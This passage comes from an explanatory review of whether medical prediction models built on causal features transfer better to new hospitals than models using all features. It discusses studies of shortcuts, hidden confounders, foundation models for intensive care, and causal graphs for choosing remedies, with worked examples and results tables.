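The theorem also doesn't imply that developers must supply the causal structure. A large network might learn it from varied data, so an opponent of hand-drawn graphs could welcome the theorem. But Richens and Everitt point out that records of a disease and a symptom from one setting generally don't show which causes the other. When they don't, no algorithm can learn the direction from those records. An agent that only has to handle a few shifts, such as a change of scanner, needs less causal knowledge.

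The original proof also excludes decisions that affect the outcome, so it doesn't cover a risk score that leads doctors to treat the patient. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to such decisions.

### The argument in precision medicine

Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022) apply these ideas to patient care in *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, writing that "causal relationships are stable across different environments". Testing a model on data from many hospitals is often too expensive, so they regard structure supplied by experts as essential for robustness. They also argue that precision medicine needs causal models because choosing a treatment means comparing what would happen to the patient with and without it.

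The main example is the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. If the hospital with the most Alzheimer's patients also has the most powerful scanner, the scanner becomes a shortcut, much as the hospital did for pneumonia. Age causes a different problem because it raises the risk of Alzheimer's and also shrinks the brain, as the disease does. A network can therefore mistake a healthy old brain for a diseased one.

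Sanchez and colleagues tested a way to reduce confounding by age. They used a generative model to produce images of how each patient's brain would look at other ages with the same disease status, then trained a network on these and the real images. Among patients aged 80 to 90, the network's precision, the share of its positive diagnoses that were correct, rose from 75.5% to 84.2%. In the two younger groups, it rose by 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points. The share of true cases that the network detected fell by about a percentage point in two of the three age groups and rose in the other. Knowing that age is a confounder therefore helped, but the training and test images came from the same research database, so the result is better evidence about fairness between age groups than about performance at a new hospital.

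Other advocates make a similar case with some qualifications. In *Causality in digital medicine* (2021), a set of interviews in *Nature Communications*, the computational biologist Caroline Uhler described networks that learned to classify skin lesions and treated bandages as signs of malignancy. She concluded that medicine needs methods that can identify causal features. Strictly speaking, a melanoma's appearance is an effect of the disease, so her proposal is closer to Saria's stable predictors than to a model built on causes. Ben Glocker, a medical imaging researcher, acknowledged in the same article that many causal assumptions will remain untestable. Richens, then at Babylon Health, said that non-causal methods are "totally appropriate for many tasks" and cause trouble only where the task is causal, such as predicting the result of an intervention.

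*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) reviews networks that combine causal graphs with deep learning. Its opening figure shows a screening system whose accuracy falls from 94% at one hospital to 73% at another because it relied on spurious features, while the causal features remain invariant. The example is illustrative, and the figure names no dataset or study for the two percentages, so they are not evidence of how much shortcuts reduce accuracy or how much of that loss causal models would prevent. Mesinovic and colleagues also warn of "causal-washing", the adoption of causal terms without rigorous evidence.

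## The case for using every feature and more data

Critics of causal prediction models accept the theorems but doubt that real hospitals satisfy their assumptions. They expect a model to do better at a new hospital if it uses every recorded feature and is trained on data from as many places as possible. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) supports this view with experiments on 16 prediction tasks. A later section covers those experiments.

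### The cost of leaving features out

A feature can carry information about a disease without causing it. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, for example, so high blood pressure helps to identify people who have diabetes. With enough data, an extra feature can't make the best in-domain predictor worse, because the predictor doesn't have to use it. Removing features can make it much worse, and a strict causal selection removes nearly all of them. Nastl and Hardt had 7,491 features for predicting death in hospital from intensive-care records. They were confident that 5 were causes and thought it at least plausible that 1,445 were.

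Accepting this loss protects against the worst case, but the model also does worse at hospitals that barely differ from the first. Nastl and Hardt point out that when shifts are mild, other predictors can have a much smaller error than the causal one. In their simulations, the shift had to be strong before causal features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy. The worked example in the previous section showed the same pattern. A health service that runs one model at 200 hospitals may also care more about the total number of mistakes than about the worst hospital, although patients at that hospital would then face more mistakes.

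### Missing causes and the features that stand in for them

The min-max guarantee requires data on every direct cause of the outcome, which medical records rarely contain. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that this explains why standard training with all features often does so well.

They consider a hidden confounder U of the inputs X and the outcome Y. Domains differ only in how common each value of U is. A patient with given values of X and U then has the same risk everywhere, but a model that can't see U has to average over its possible values:

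P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X)

The first factor on the right is invariant, but the second changes with the frequency of U, so P(Y | X) changes even though every causal mechanism stays the same.

Suppose smoking raises both blood pressure and the risk of stroke, high blood pressure also causes strokes, and smoking is missing from the records. High blood pressure affects 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Among people who have it, 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers later have a stroke. At a hospital where 10% of patients smoke, a quarter of those with high blood pressure are smokers, and their stroke risk as a group is 8%. At a second hospital, where half of the patients smoke, three quarters of those with high blood pressure are smokers, and the risk is 16%. A model trained at the first hospital on blood pressure alone would predict half the true risk for these patients,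 even though high blood pressure is a cause of stroke.

Suppose the model also uses a blood test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, and the test is positive in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, whatever their blood pressure. For patients with high blood pressure and a positive test, the risk is 16% at the first hospital and 19.4% at the second. With a negative test, it is 4.6% and 8%. The gap between the hospitals has shrunk from 8 percentage points to about 3.4. Cotinine does not cause strokes in this example, so a model restricted to causes would leave it out. A feature that recorded smoking perfectly would close the gap.

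Reddy and colleagues call such features informative covariates. They help predict the outcome when the other inputs and the domain are known, although they are neither causes nor effects of it. According to the paper's theorem, adding them reduces concept shift, as in the example. One step of the proof relies on a rule that only "usually" holds, so adding them tends to reduce concept shift but may not always do so.

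Another of their results concerns how a model should treat differences between domains. Let Ŷ be the prediction, φ(X) the features that the model extracts from its inputs, and E the domain, and let I(A; B | C) be the information that A and B share once C is known. If the inputs are either all causes or all effects of the outcome, and U affects both, they derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

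The left side is the information that the prediction gives about the outcome. On the right, the first term is the information that the extracted features give about the outcome within each domain, and the second is the information that the model fails to use. No term rewards invariance, so Reddy and colleagues recommend learning relations specific to each domain. A weakness of the proof is that it uses which paths are open in the causal graph to conclude that one association is at least as strong as another, but a graph doesn't determine the strength of associations.

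Their simulations illustrate the mechanism better. In the first, Y rose with X within every domain, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Invariant risk minimization and two other methods for handling distribution shift produced a similar error. Adding summary statistics for each domain, such as the mean and spread of X, restored the correct direction, and adding an informative covariate improved the predictions further. To use the summary statistics at a new hospital, a developer would need records from a group of its patients, but not their outcomes.

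The second simulation used the equations X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise, with up to 20 extra features, each equal to 0.1U + noise. The mean of U was −2 or 2 in the training domains and 0 or 4 in the test domains. The error fell as the number of extra features rose from 0 to 20. Each extra feature gives little information about U, but combining them partly cancels out their separate noise.

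In these simulations, the extra features depend on U in the same way everywhere, which is itself an invariance assumption. If many patients at the second hospital had quit smoking and wore nicotine patches, a positive cotinine test would mean something different there. The test would then be a shortcut feature, and including it could make predictions worse.

Reddy and colleagues also used eight real datasets, three of them on diabetes, hypertension and hospital readmission and the others mostly on income, benefits and employment. They compared features that are clearly causes, a larger set that also includes possible causes, and all features. The average out-of-domain accuracy was as follows for the two methods with standard training:

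| Method | Clear causes only | Clear and possible causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from adding possible causes. Adding the remaining features helped XGBoost very slightly, and three of the five methods did somewhat worse with all features than with only the causes and possible causes. This is good evidence against restricting models to known causes, but only weak evidence for using features that nobody suspects of being causes.

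It is also unclear whether hidden confounding explains the pattern. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the domains differ and found every kind of shift, which they took as a sign of hidden confounders. Differences in how the domains define the outcome could produce the same shifts. Some of the estimates are also impossible, because a yes-or-no outcome can share at most one bit of information with anything else, and the figures for concept shift are close to two bits in seven of the eight datasets. The team asked GPT-4o to name possible hidden confounders, and its suggestions for hypertension, such as stress and diet, are plausible but untested.

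### Causal relations that vary between places

Even if a developer knew which features were causes, those features might have different effects elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt cite the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people assume. They give the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Similarly, salt raises blood pressure more in people whose kidneys excrete it poorly, so its average effect depends on the local population.

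Supporters of causal models can reply that something must explain the difference. If it was teachers' experience, a complete graph would include it, and the effect of class size would be stable among teachers with the same experience. This is a fair answer in principle, but it again requires the developer to measure every relevant cause. Cartwright's argument weakens the reason for preferring causes, but it doesn't show that non-causal relations are any more stable, and doctors' habits probably vary more between hospitals than the effects of salt do.

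### When the best classifier carries over

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why standard training might be enough. They write that if all domains are "positive reweightings of one another", the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one domain also makes the fewest in every other. This condition means that every domain contains the same kinds of patients, but in different proportions. Standard methods often come close to the best possible classifier on tabular data with few features, so a developer could try to approximate it.

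As stated, the observation is too general. Let w(x, y) be the positive weight that the new domain gives to patients with inputs x and outcome y. The risk there is

P_new(y | x) = w(x, y) P(y | x) / Σ_y′ w(x, y′) P(y′ | x).

If the weight depends only on x, it cancels, so the risk for given inputs, P(y | x), stays the same, and so does the best classifier. This is covariate shift. The best classifier also stays the same if the inputs determine the outcome, because P(y | x) is then 0 or 1 and no positive weight can change it. In other cases, the best classifier may change.

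The pneumonia example from the first section is such a case, because the second hospital is a positive reweighting of the first, with less weight on sick patients and more on healthy ones. At the first hospital, a patient with the X-ray finding has an 81% probability of pneumonia, so the classifier with the fewest errors diagnoses pneumonia in everyone with the finding. At the second hospital the probability is 9%, so the best classifier diagnoses nobody. It is wrong only for the 1.2% of patients who have pneumonia, while the first hospital's classifier would be wrong for 10.1% of patients there.

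The observation can still hold approximately. For a patient with a 99% risk, the move to a new domain would have to multiply the odds of the healthy outcome by more than 99 before the best decision changed. Extra features that bring the risks closer to 0 or 1 therefore make a classifier's decisions less likely to change in a new domain. By the same formula, proxies for a hidden confounder U also help. If domains differ only in the distribution of U, the weights depend only on U, and the change is an ordinary covariate shift for a model whose inputs reveal U.

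The argument fails for shortcuts. If a watermark accompanies disease at one hospital and health at another, the weights depend on both the input and the outcome. If a hospital prints no watermark, reweighting data from hospitals that always print one can't reproduce its data, because images without a watermark never occurred in training. The observation also applies only to yes-or-no decisions, so a model could keep making the best decisions at a new hospital while its predicted risks were badly calibrated.

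### How varied data weaken a shortcut

More varied data can address shortcuts directly. Standard training gives weight to a cue only if the cue reduces the average error on the pooled data, so a watermark that predicts disease at one hospital loses influence as data are added from hospitals where it doesn't. When Zech and colleagues equalized the pneumonia rate in the data from two hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its training hospitals. In the worked example, standard training on equal amounts of data from hospitals with a = 1 and a = −1 would give the marker no weight, so the developer would arrive at the causal model without drawing a graph.

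Researchers have tested this approach mainly in intensive care, because several countries have released large sets of records. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2026) describes ICareFM, a foundation model, which is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. Its training data cover 650,000 patient stays in the United States, Europe and China, with over a billion measurements. ICareFM outperformed conventional models and earlier foundation models in tests that included hospitals absent from its training data.

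The project also found that quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the data from the hospital itself (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*). The value of outside data therefore grows roughly with the square root of their quantity, so more data keep helping, but each additional patient helps less. If 100,000 outside patients were worth 2,000 local ones, 400,000 would be worth 4,000, and it would take 10 million to match 20,000.

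Londschien and colleagues made similar measurements with smaller, tree-based models on nine databases containing 400,000 patients. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They added nothing once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For a children's hospital in China, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine, two substances measured in blood. The benefit thus depends heavily on how closely the new patients resemble those in the training data.

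Larger models may extend these limits. CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, hosted a talk by Moritz Fuchs of the Bosch Health Campus, who helped to evaluate ICareFM with data from 1.1 million stays. At a hospital in Stuttgart, an adapted version of ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. Because this version was adapted, the result is weaker evidence about hospitals where a model must work unchanged.

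Two other studies found that outside data help most when local data are scarce, and a third tested a way to train on several hospitals' records without pooling them:

- *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, a 2018 study of deaths in hospital, found that a hospital needed a large sample of its own before a local model came close to one trained on pooled data from elsewhere.
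- *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) tested a pretrained model on a dataset it had not seen. After further training on that dataset it beat conventional models, particularly when fewer than 5,000 samples were available.
- MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a study of 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations in three American health systems. Federated training, in which the health systems train a shared model but each keeps its own patients' records, retained most of the performance of training on pooled records.

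Building a larger model without more data does not have the same effect. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) found that gains levelled off, apparently because models with more than 28 million parameters needed over a hundred times as much data as the researchers had. The larger models began to memorise patients. There is also little evidence from clinical use. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility safety or effectiveness* notes that researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models to support intensive care decisions, but hospitals use only a handful.

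These comparisons don't show whether the large models rely less on shortcuts, since a model can improve at new hospitals by learning more about disease. Success with more data also doesn't rule out a benefit from causal methods. Londschien and colleagues found that, in the most favourable cases, anchor regression roughly doubled the number of local patients their outside data could replace. By the square-root rule, a developer would need four times as much outside data to get the same gain without anchor regression. These cases assume the best setting of the method, which is hard to choose in advance.

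### More data from hospitals with the same habits

Supporters of causal models reply that extra data weaken a shortcut only if they come from places where the correlation is different. In the worked example, adding data from a hundred more hospitals with a = 1 would leave the marker's weight at one half. Pooling data from different hospitals can even create a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues did this, their network learned to tell a hospital with many pneumonia cases from one with few.

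Londschien and colleagues give an example of a habit that many hospitals share. Doctors prescribe vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them are more likely to die. A model trained on a million such patients would learn this correlation precisely. The correlation would improve predictions wherever doctors prescribed the same way, and by the definition used here it would not be a shortcut there. But if a new guideline led doctors to give the drugs earlier, to less ill patients, the model would overestimate those patients' risk. To weaken the correlation in advance, a developer would need data from hospitals that already prescribe differently, and would have to suspect the prescribing habit to know to look for them.

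## The case for using causal graphs to choose a remedy

A hospital that buys new monitors needs a different fix from one that starts admitting healthier patients, even if a prediction model fails in the same way at both. A third group of researchers therefore draws a causal graph to work out what differs between two settings, then picks a remedy that suits the difference, rather than recommending one training method or type of feature for every model. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) state this position most fully in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, where they write that no universal algorithm exists and that causality is not "a panacea for all data shift problems".

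This is a weaker claim than saying that models should use only causes. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, who belong to the same British research hub, concede in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that the insights of causality "cannot be reduced to just principles for feature selection". They point out, for example, that records of a cause may be too noisy to help with prediction.

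### A sepsis model and two monitors

Butler and colleagues begin with a fictional model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It works well at the hospital that developed it but badly at another, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators retrain the model with importance weighting, which counts some patients more heavily so that the inputs as a whole resemble those at the new hospital, but this barely helps. They then notice that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to correct the readings.

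An example shows why weighting fails here. Suppose the new monitor reads blood pressure 10 points too low, and the risk of sepsis is 20% at a true pressure of 90 and 10% at 100. A patient with a true pressure of 100 gets a reading of 90, so the model predicts 20% instead of 10%. Weighting changes how much the training patients with a reading of 90 count, but 20% of them still have sepsis, so the model still predicts 20%. Adding 10 points to every reading from the new monitor corrects the prediction without retraining.

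### How the graph marks a shift

The notation resembles the selection diagrams of transportability theory. Circles stand for variables, with a different style for those that nobody recorded, and a colour marks the prediction target. As in those diagrams, arrows from a square point to whatever may differ between settings, which can be hospitals or, for example, the years before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A missing arrow is the stronger claim, because it means that a variable's distribution, given its causes, stays the same. With square brackets for the square, the two main examples look like this:

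- sepsis → true vital signs → recorded vital signs ← [monitor]
- smoking → lung cancer → weight loss ← [screening policy]

The second graph also includes age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status, which confound the relationship between smoking and lung cancer. British screening covers people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and doctors test others only if they have symptoms. If the programme covered a wider age range and people who had never smoked, doctors would find some cancers earlier, before the patients had lost much weight.

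Suppose 5% of a model's patients have lung cancer, and 60% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it have lost weight. A patient with weight loss then has a 24% risk of cancer. If earlier detection cuts the share of cancer patients who have lost weight from 60% to 30%, that risk falls to 14%, and the risk for a patient without weight loss rises from 2.3% to 3.9%. Given this graph, a developer could keep what the model had learned about smoking and re-estimate only the part that concerns weight loss.

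That conclusion depends on the graph having no arrow from the screening policy to the diagnosis. But the target is a diagnosis of lung cancer, and wider screening would also lead to more diagnoses, particularly among people who have never smoked. If the graph included that arrow, smoking would no longer be a stable predictor either.

### One changed risk, several possible causes

Developers can't tell from a change in P(Y | X) alone what caused it. Butler and colleagues list three possibilities: a different causal mechanism, a different distribution of a hidden confounder, and selection of patients. In the stroke example from the previous section, patients with high blood pressure had an 8% risk at one hospital and a 16% risk at another, because the other hospital had more smokers. Several explanations would fit the same two figures, and each calls for its own remedy:

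- If more patients smoke and the records omit smoking, the developer should start recording it or add a proxy, such as the cotinine test.
- If the blood-pressure cuffs read too low, so that only patients with very high pressure pass the threshold, someone should correct the readings.
- If the hospital admits people with high blood pressure only when they have another risk factor, the developer can weight patients by their chance of admission.
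- If doctors there also count minor strokes, someone has to relabel the outcomes under one definition.
- If high blood pressure really does more harm in that population, the developer should refit the model to local data.

A hospital with enough outcome data of its own could refit the model, raising the predicted risk to 16%, without finding out why the original prediction was too low. But if smoking is the reason, the refitted model would still predict 16% for both smokers, whose risk is 20%, and non-smokers, whose risk is 4%. The graph is most useful before a hospital has collected outcomes, or when it points to a variable worth measuring.

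### Matching shifts to remedies in medical imaging

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, had already matched shifts in imaging data to remedies. They first ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To find out, they consider whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so a model that predicts the result from the photograph predicts a cause from its effect. The edit would change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on the same photograph, and editing a scan would change the tumour outline that a radiologist draws on it, so in these cases the image causes the label.

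Castro and colleagues also separate the image from the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A new scanner and a new form of the disease both change how patients with the disease look in images, P(X | Y). Only the new scanner leaves the anatomy as it was, so adjusting the images can help in that case and not in the other. They name five shifts:

| What differs between the settings | Name | Remedy |
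|---|---|---|
| Patients' ages, diets or other traits, where the image causes the label | Population shift | Often none, if the training data cover such patients; reweight if the model is too simple |
| How annotators label the same image | Annotation shift | No clear solution; may require relabelling |
| How common the disease is | Prevalence shift | Put the new rate into Bayes' rule, or reweight by outcome |
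| How the disease alters the body | Manifestation shift | None without strong assumptions |
| Scanner, resolution or protocol | Acquisition shift | Align the images and normalise their brightness, or train for features that do not depend on the scanner |

In the first section's example, the model overstated pneumonia risk ninefold, and the remedy for prevalence shift would correct that error. For annotation and manifestation shift, developers mostly learn from the graph that they need new labels or data. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that causal reasoning may not solve any of these problems by itself. They value it as a way to state assumptions openly enough for other researchers to dispute them.

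### When to recalibrate

The direction of the arrow between inputs and outcome also affects which measure of performance stays the same when case mix changes, according to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). The paper defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are. A model that predicts heart attacks from age and cholesterol predicts an effect from its causes. When case mix changes, P(Y | X) stays the same, so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC usually changes. A model that detects a current heart attack from chest pain predicts a cause from its effects. In that case P(X | Y) stays the same, so the AUC does too, but the calibration changes.

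Developers should expect to recalibrate a model of the chest-pain type at every new hospital, but a fall in AUC alone is not a reason to refit a model of the cholesterol type. Van Amsterdam argues that if neither calibration nor AUC changes, the hospitals probably had similar patients, so the test provides little evidence of robustness.

Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC between the original study and the validation was about eight times as large for models that predict future outcomes as for diagnostic models. This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, concerned diagnosis. The data included no measures of calibration, so the half of the theory about calibration remains untested. Diagnostic models can also break the rule. In the first section's example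 of severe and mild pneumonia, a change in severity alters P(X | Y), and he notes that reviews of real diagnostic models have found such variation.

### The recommended sequence of decisions

Butler and colleagues arrange the work in four stages and expect developers to go back and forth between them:

1. **Define the problem.** Clinicians and engineers agree on what to predict, which inputs to use and where the model will run. They also ask whether the records lack an important variable that someone could collect.
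2. **Describe the causes.** The team draws the graph, including unrecorded variables, and adds arrows from the setting. Knowing the size or mathematical form of a shift helps too. In recordings of brain activity, for example, a drifting reference voltage adds a similar amount to all nearby signals, so subtracting a common average largely removes it.
3. **Check what is feasible.** The team looks for inputs that no expected shift affects, and uses a model limited to these as a baseline. Adding unstable inputs may still pay if the shift is weak. The team also decides whether the model may adapt after deployment. Adaptation lets it learn from the new hospital's data, but costs computing power and raises privacy problems, since a retrained model might memorise personal information.
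4. **Choose a strategy.** The options include dropping features, reweighting, editing the training data, training for invariance and adapting to the new site. The team compares the candidates on data where it can.

Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether dementia will become severe within two years. Its inputs are the protein p-tau217 and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only for advanced symptoms, so taking it is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained at those clinics would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. They recommend dropping donepezil from the model and keeping the protein. The developer may keep donepezil if a stress test shows that including it does little harm to predictions, or if data from the new clinic are available for reweighting.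 The advice depends on donepezil not itself delaying severe dementia. If it does, a new prescribing policy also changes the outcome, and the protein's relation to the outcome is no longer stable.

Another case is readmission for heart failure. Severe asthma and heart failure both lead to admission, so among inpatients asthma seems to protect against heart failure, just as appendicitis seemed to protect against pneumonia in the first section. The proposed remedy is to weight each inpatient by 1/P(admission | asthma, heart failure).

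In the pneumonia example, 810 of the 1,000 people had neither disease. If the hospital admitted one in ten of them, the pneumonia rate among inpatients without appendicitis would be 90 out of 171, or 53%. Counting each of those 81 extra patients ten times gives 90 out of 900, the true rate of 10%. But calculating the weights requires data on people the hospital turned away. If it admitted nobody who had neither disease, as in the original example, no weights could replace the missing group. The weighted model also describes the general population, whereas the next hospital selects its inpatients through its own admission policy, so part of the association would remain among them.

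### Evidence that drawing graphs helps

Butler and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and did not build or test the models. They acknowledge that real graphs are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in workflow or professional norms may be hard to describe formally. Developers also have to foresee a shift to include it in a graph. Machlanski and colleagues examined three of the datasets on which Nastl and Hardt's models with all features most outperformed those with only causal features. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while the relation hardly changed for many of the other features. This may explain why using every feature worked, but Machlanski and colleagues saw these changes only after the fact, and a developer would have to predict them from a graph.

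Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether knowing the causal graph improves training. Some methods force a network to extract features that are independent of a nuisance variable, such as a watermark, either across all patients or only among patients with the same diagnosis. In Bellamy and colleagues' example, lung opacity and watermark correlate across all patients because infection affects both, so requiring independence across all patients would make the network discard the opacity too. Requiring it only within each diagnosis avoids this, but can be wrong under a different graph. Kaur and colleagues proved that no single requirement of this kind is valid for every type of shift.

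They then derived the requirement from the graph. On photographs of toys in which the lighting correlated with the type of toy, their method classified 85.4% correctly in a new domain, compared with 66.7% for the best of 15 other methods. When both lighting and camera angle shifted, its accuracy was 69.6%. Swapping the roles of lighting and camera angle in the graph reduced this to 65.1%, little better than the 64.0% from standard training. A correct graph helped on these images, but the researchers had designed the shifts themselves and tuned every method on data resembling the test domain, which a developer would not have for an unseen hospital.

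In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) drew a causal graph from the literature, added 13 arrows after checking it against data from 1,737 older people, and used it to simulate new populations. When the average age fell from 73 to 35, the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew by about 1 percentage point for a logistic regression that used only direct causes of impairment, 3 points for one that used all variables, and 30 points for one that used only direct effects. But models with all variables had a higher AUC than models with causes alone in every setting. The simulated patients also came from the same graph that had sorted the variables into causes and effects, so the study can't show whether the graph was right. There is a reason to doubt it, because the fitted equations made impairment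 less likely with age.

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. Butler and colleagues write that such joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". Some methods can handle particular combinations of shifts. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents an estimator of how a fixed model will perform at other intensive-care hospitals when the patients differ and doctors record the outcome for only some of them. The estimator was the least biased in tests with simulated outcomes, but it measures a model's errors and does not reduce them.

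Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test on real data in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They drew graphs for two models and used data from both settings to test which arrows from the square were present. For each variable, they weighted the patients so that its causes had the same distribution in both settings, then checked whether the variable still differed between them.

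Their first model classified skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by about 1 percentage point in data from the United States, but by almost 13 in data from Colombia. The tests showed that the patients' ages, the mix of conditions and the images themselves had all shifted.

The second model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on a Boston hospital's general units and applied it to the same hospital's cardiac units. Age, sex, past illnesses and treatments all differed between the two, probably because the reason for admission, which was not among the model's inputs, affected everything else. No inputs met a rule for selecting those whose fairness would carry over. The team also adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap from 7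 percentage points to 0.8 in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap grew from about 7 to 11.4. The graph correctly indicated that such a fix might not carry over, but it did not help the team find one that would. They advised developers to collect data early from the places where they expect to use a model, so they can run these tests before choosing a remedy.

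## Do models limited to causal features transfer better?

Models limited to causal features did not transfer better in the largest test of this question. Nastl and Hardt trained models for 16 prediction tasks, half of them in health, using three sets of features: those that clearly cause the outcome, a wider set that may cause it, and everything in the data. In every task, the models with all features had the best accuracy, or tied for the best within the margin of error, both in-domain and out-of-domain. How much this counts against causal models depends on which features the researchers treated as causes, their choice of accuracy as the measure, and whether the data contained any harmful shortcuts.

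### How the experiment worked

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a public benchmark of tabular data for testing models on groups of people they were not trained on. The other two use American surveys of medical spending and household finances. The outcomes unrelated to health include income, unemployment and voting.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting published research, government sources and, for the intensive-care data, a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as a clear cause if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The wider set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, including some that the outcome may also affect. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features.

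In the diabetes task, a model identifies which people in a health survey have been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt classed four of the 25 features as clear causes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They put obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking only in the wider set, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis, and insulin treatment can increase weight. They classed six features as effects of diabetes: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and health insurance. They included insurance because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy it.

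For each set of features, they trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 kinds in the eight tasks with enough data from at least two training domains. They ran 50 trials of each kind with different settings and kept the version that was most accurate on held-out in-domain data. They did not use the new domain's data to choose, just as a developer preparing a model for an unseen hospital could not. They trained 42,000 models for the main experiment.

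### Results for features, methods and algorithms

Models using all features had the best in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. Some of these results may therefore be ties, but models limited to causal features were never clearly better. The gap in out-of-domain accuracy between the weakest and best models varied widely by task, from about 20 percentage points for income (about 60% to 80%) to about one point for diabetes (roughly 82.5% to 83.5%).

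Limiting models to causal features rarely reduced the drop in accuracy in a new domain, which might have made a less accurate model preferable. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the clear causes. The clear causes had the smaller drop only when predicting death in hospital, where the model in effect predicted that every patient would survive and so would lose accuracy only to the extent that deaths were more common in the new domain. The drops with all features and with the wider causal set were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

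More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better in-domain than always choosing the more common answer, and they did extremely badly out-of-domain in two of the tasks. A feature that is useless alone can still help when combined with others. For example, high cholesterol alone might not raise a person's risk of diabetes above 50%, but high cholesterol and obesity together might.

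Nastl and Hardt also tried five causally motivated training methods, including invariant risk minimization, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. These methods look for relations that stay the same across the training domains, so nobody has to sort the features by hand. None improved on standard models trained on the wider causal set in any task, and their accuracy mostly fell between that of those models and that of standard models trained on the clear causes. The methods may have found much the same causal features as the researchers, or they may have had little predictive power.

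Causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from data, usually found no causes. Invariant causal prediction, the method that had identified gene effects in yeast, found causes in only 1 of 6 tasks. Two classic algorithms, PC and FCI, found causes in 4 and 1 of 14 tasks, respectively. When the algorithms found any causes, they found very few, and some were wrong. For example, PC identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although Nastl and Hardt regard it as a result. In every case, the features the algorithms selected performed worse than the wider set chosen by hand.

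People who sort features by hand will make mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check whether such mistakes mattered. They removed the clear causes one at a time, added single features to the wider set, and drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Almost no subset beat the full set.

The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether students at different schools would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model's inputs left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain the result. Perhaps some schools teach a skill earlier or better than others, so its effect on the answer varies between schools. If so, the only feature worth removing would have been a causal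 feature that acted as a shortcut.

### How many causes the models had

The table gives the number of features in each set for the eight health tasks.

| Task | All features | Clear and possible causes | Clear causes | Anti-causal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
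| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| Lead exposure in children | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
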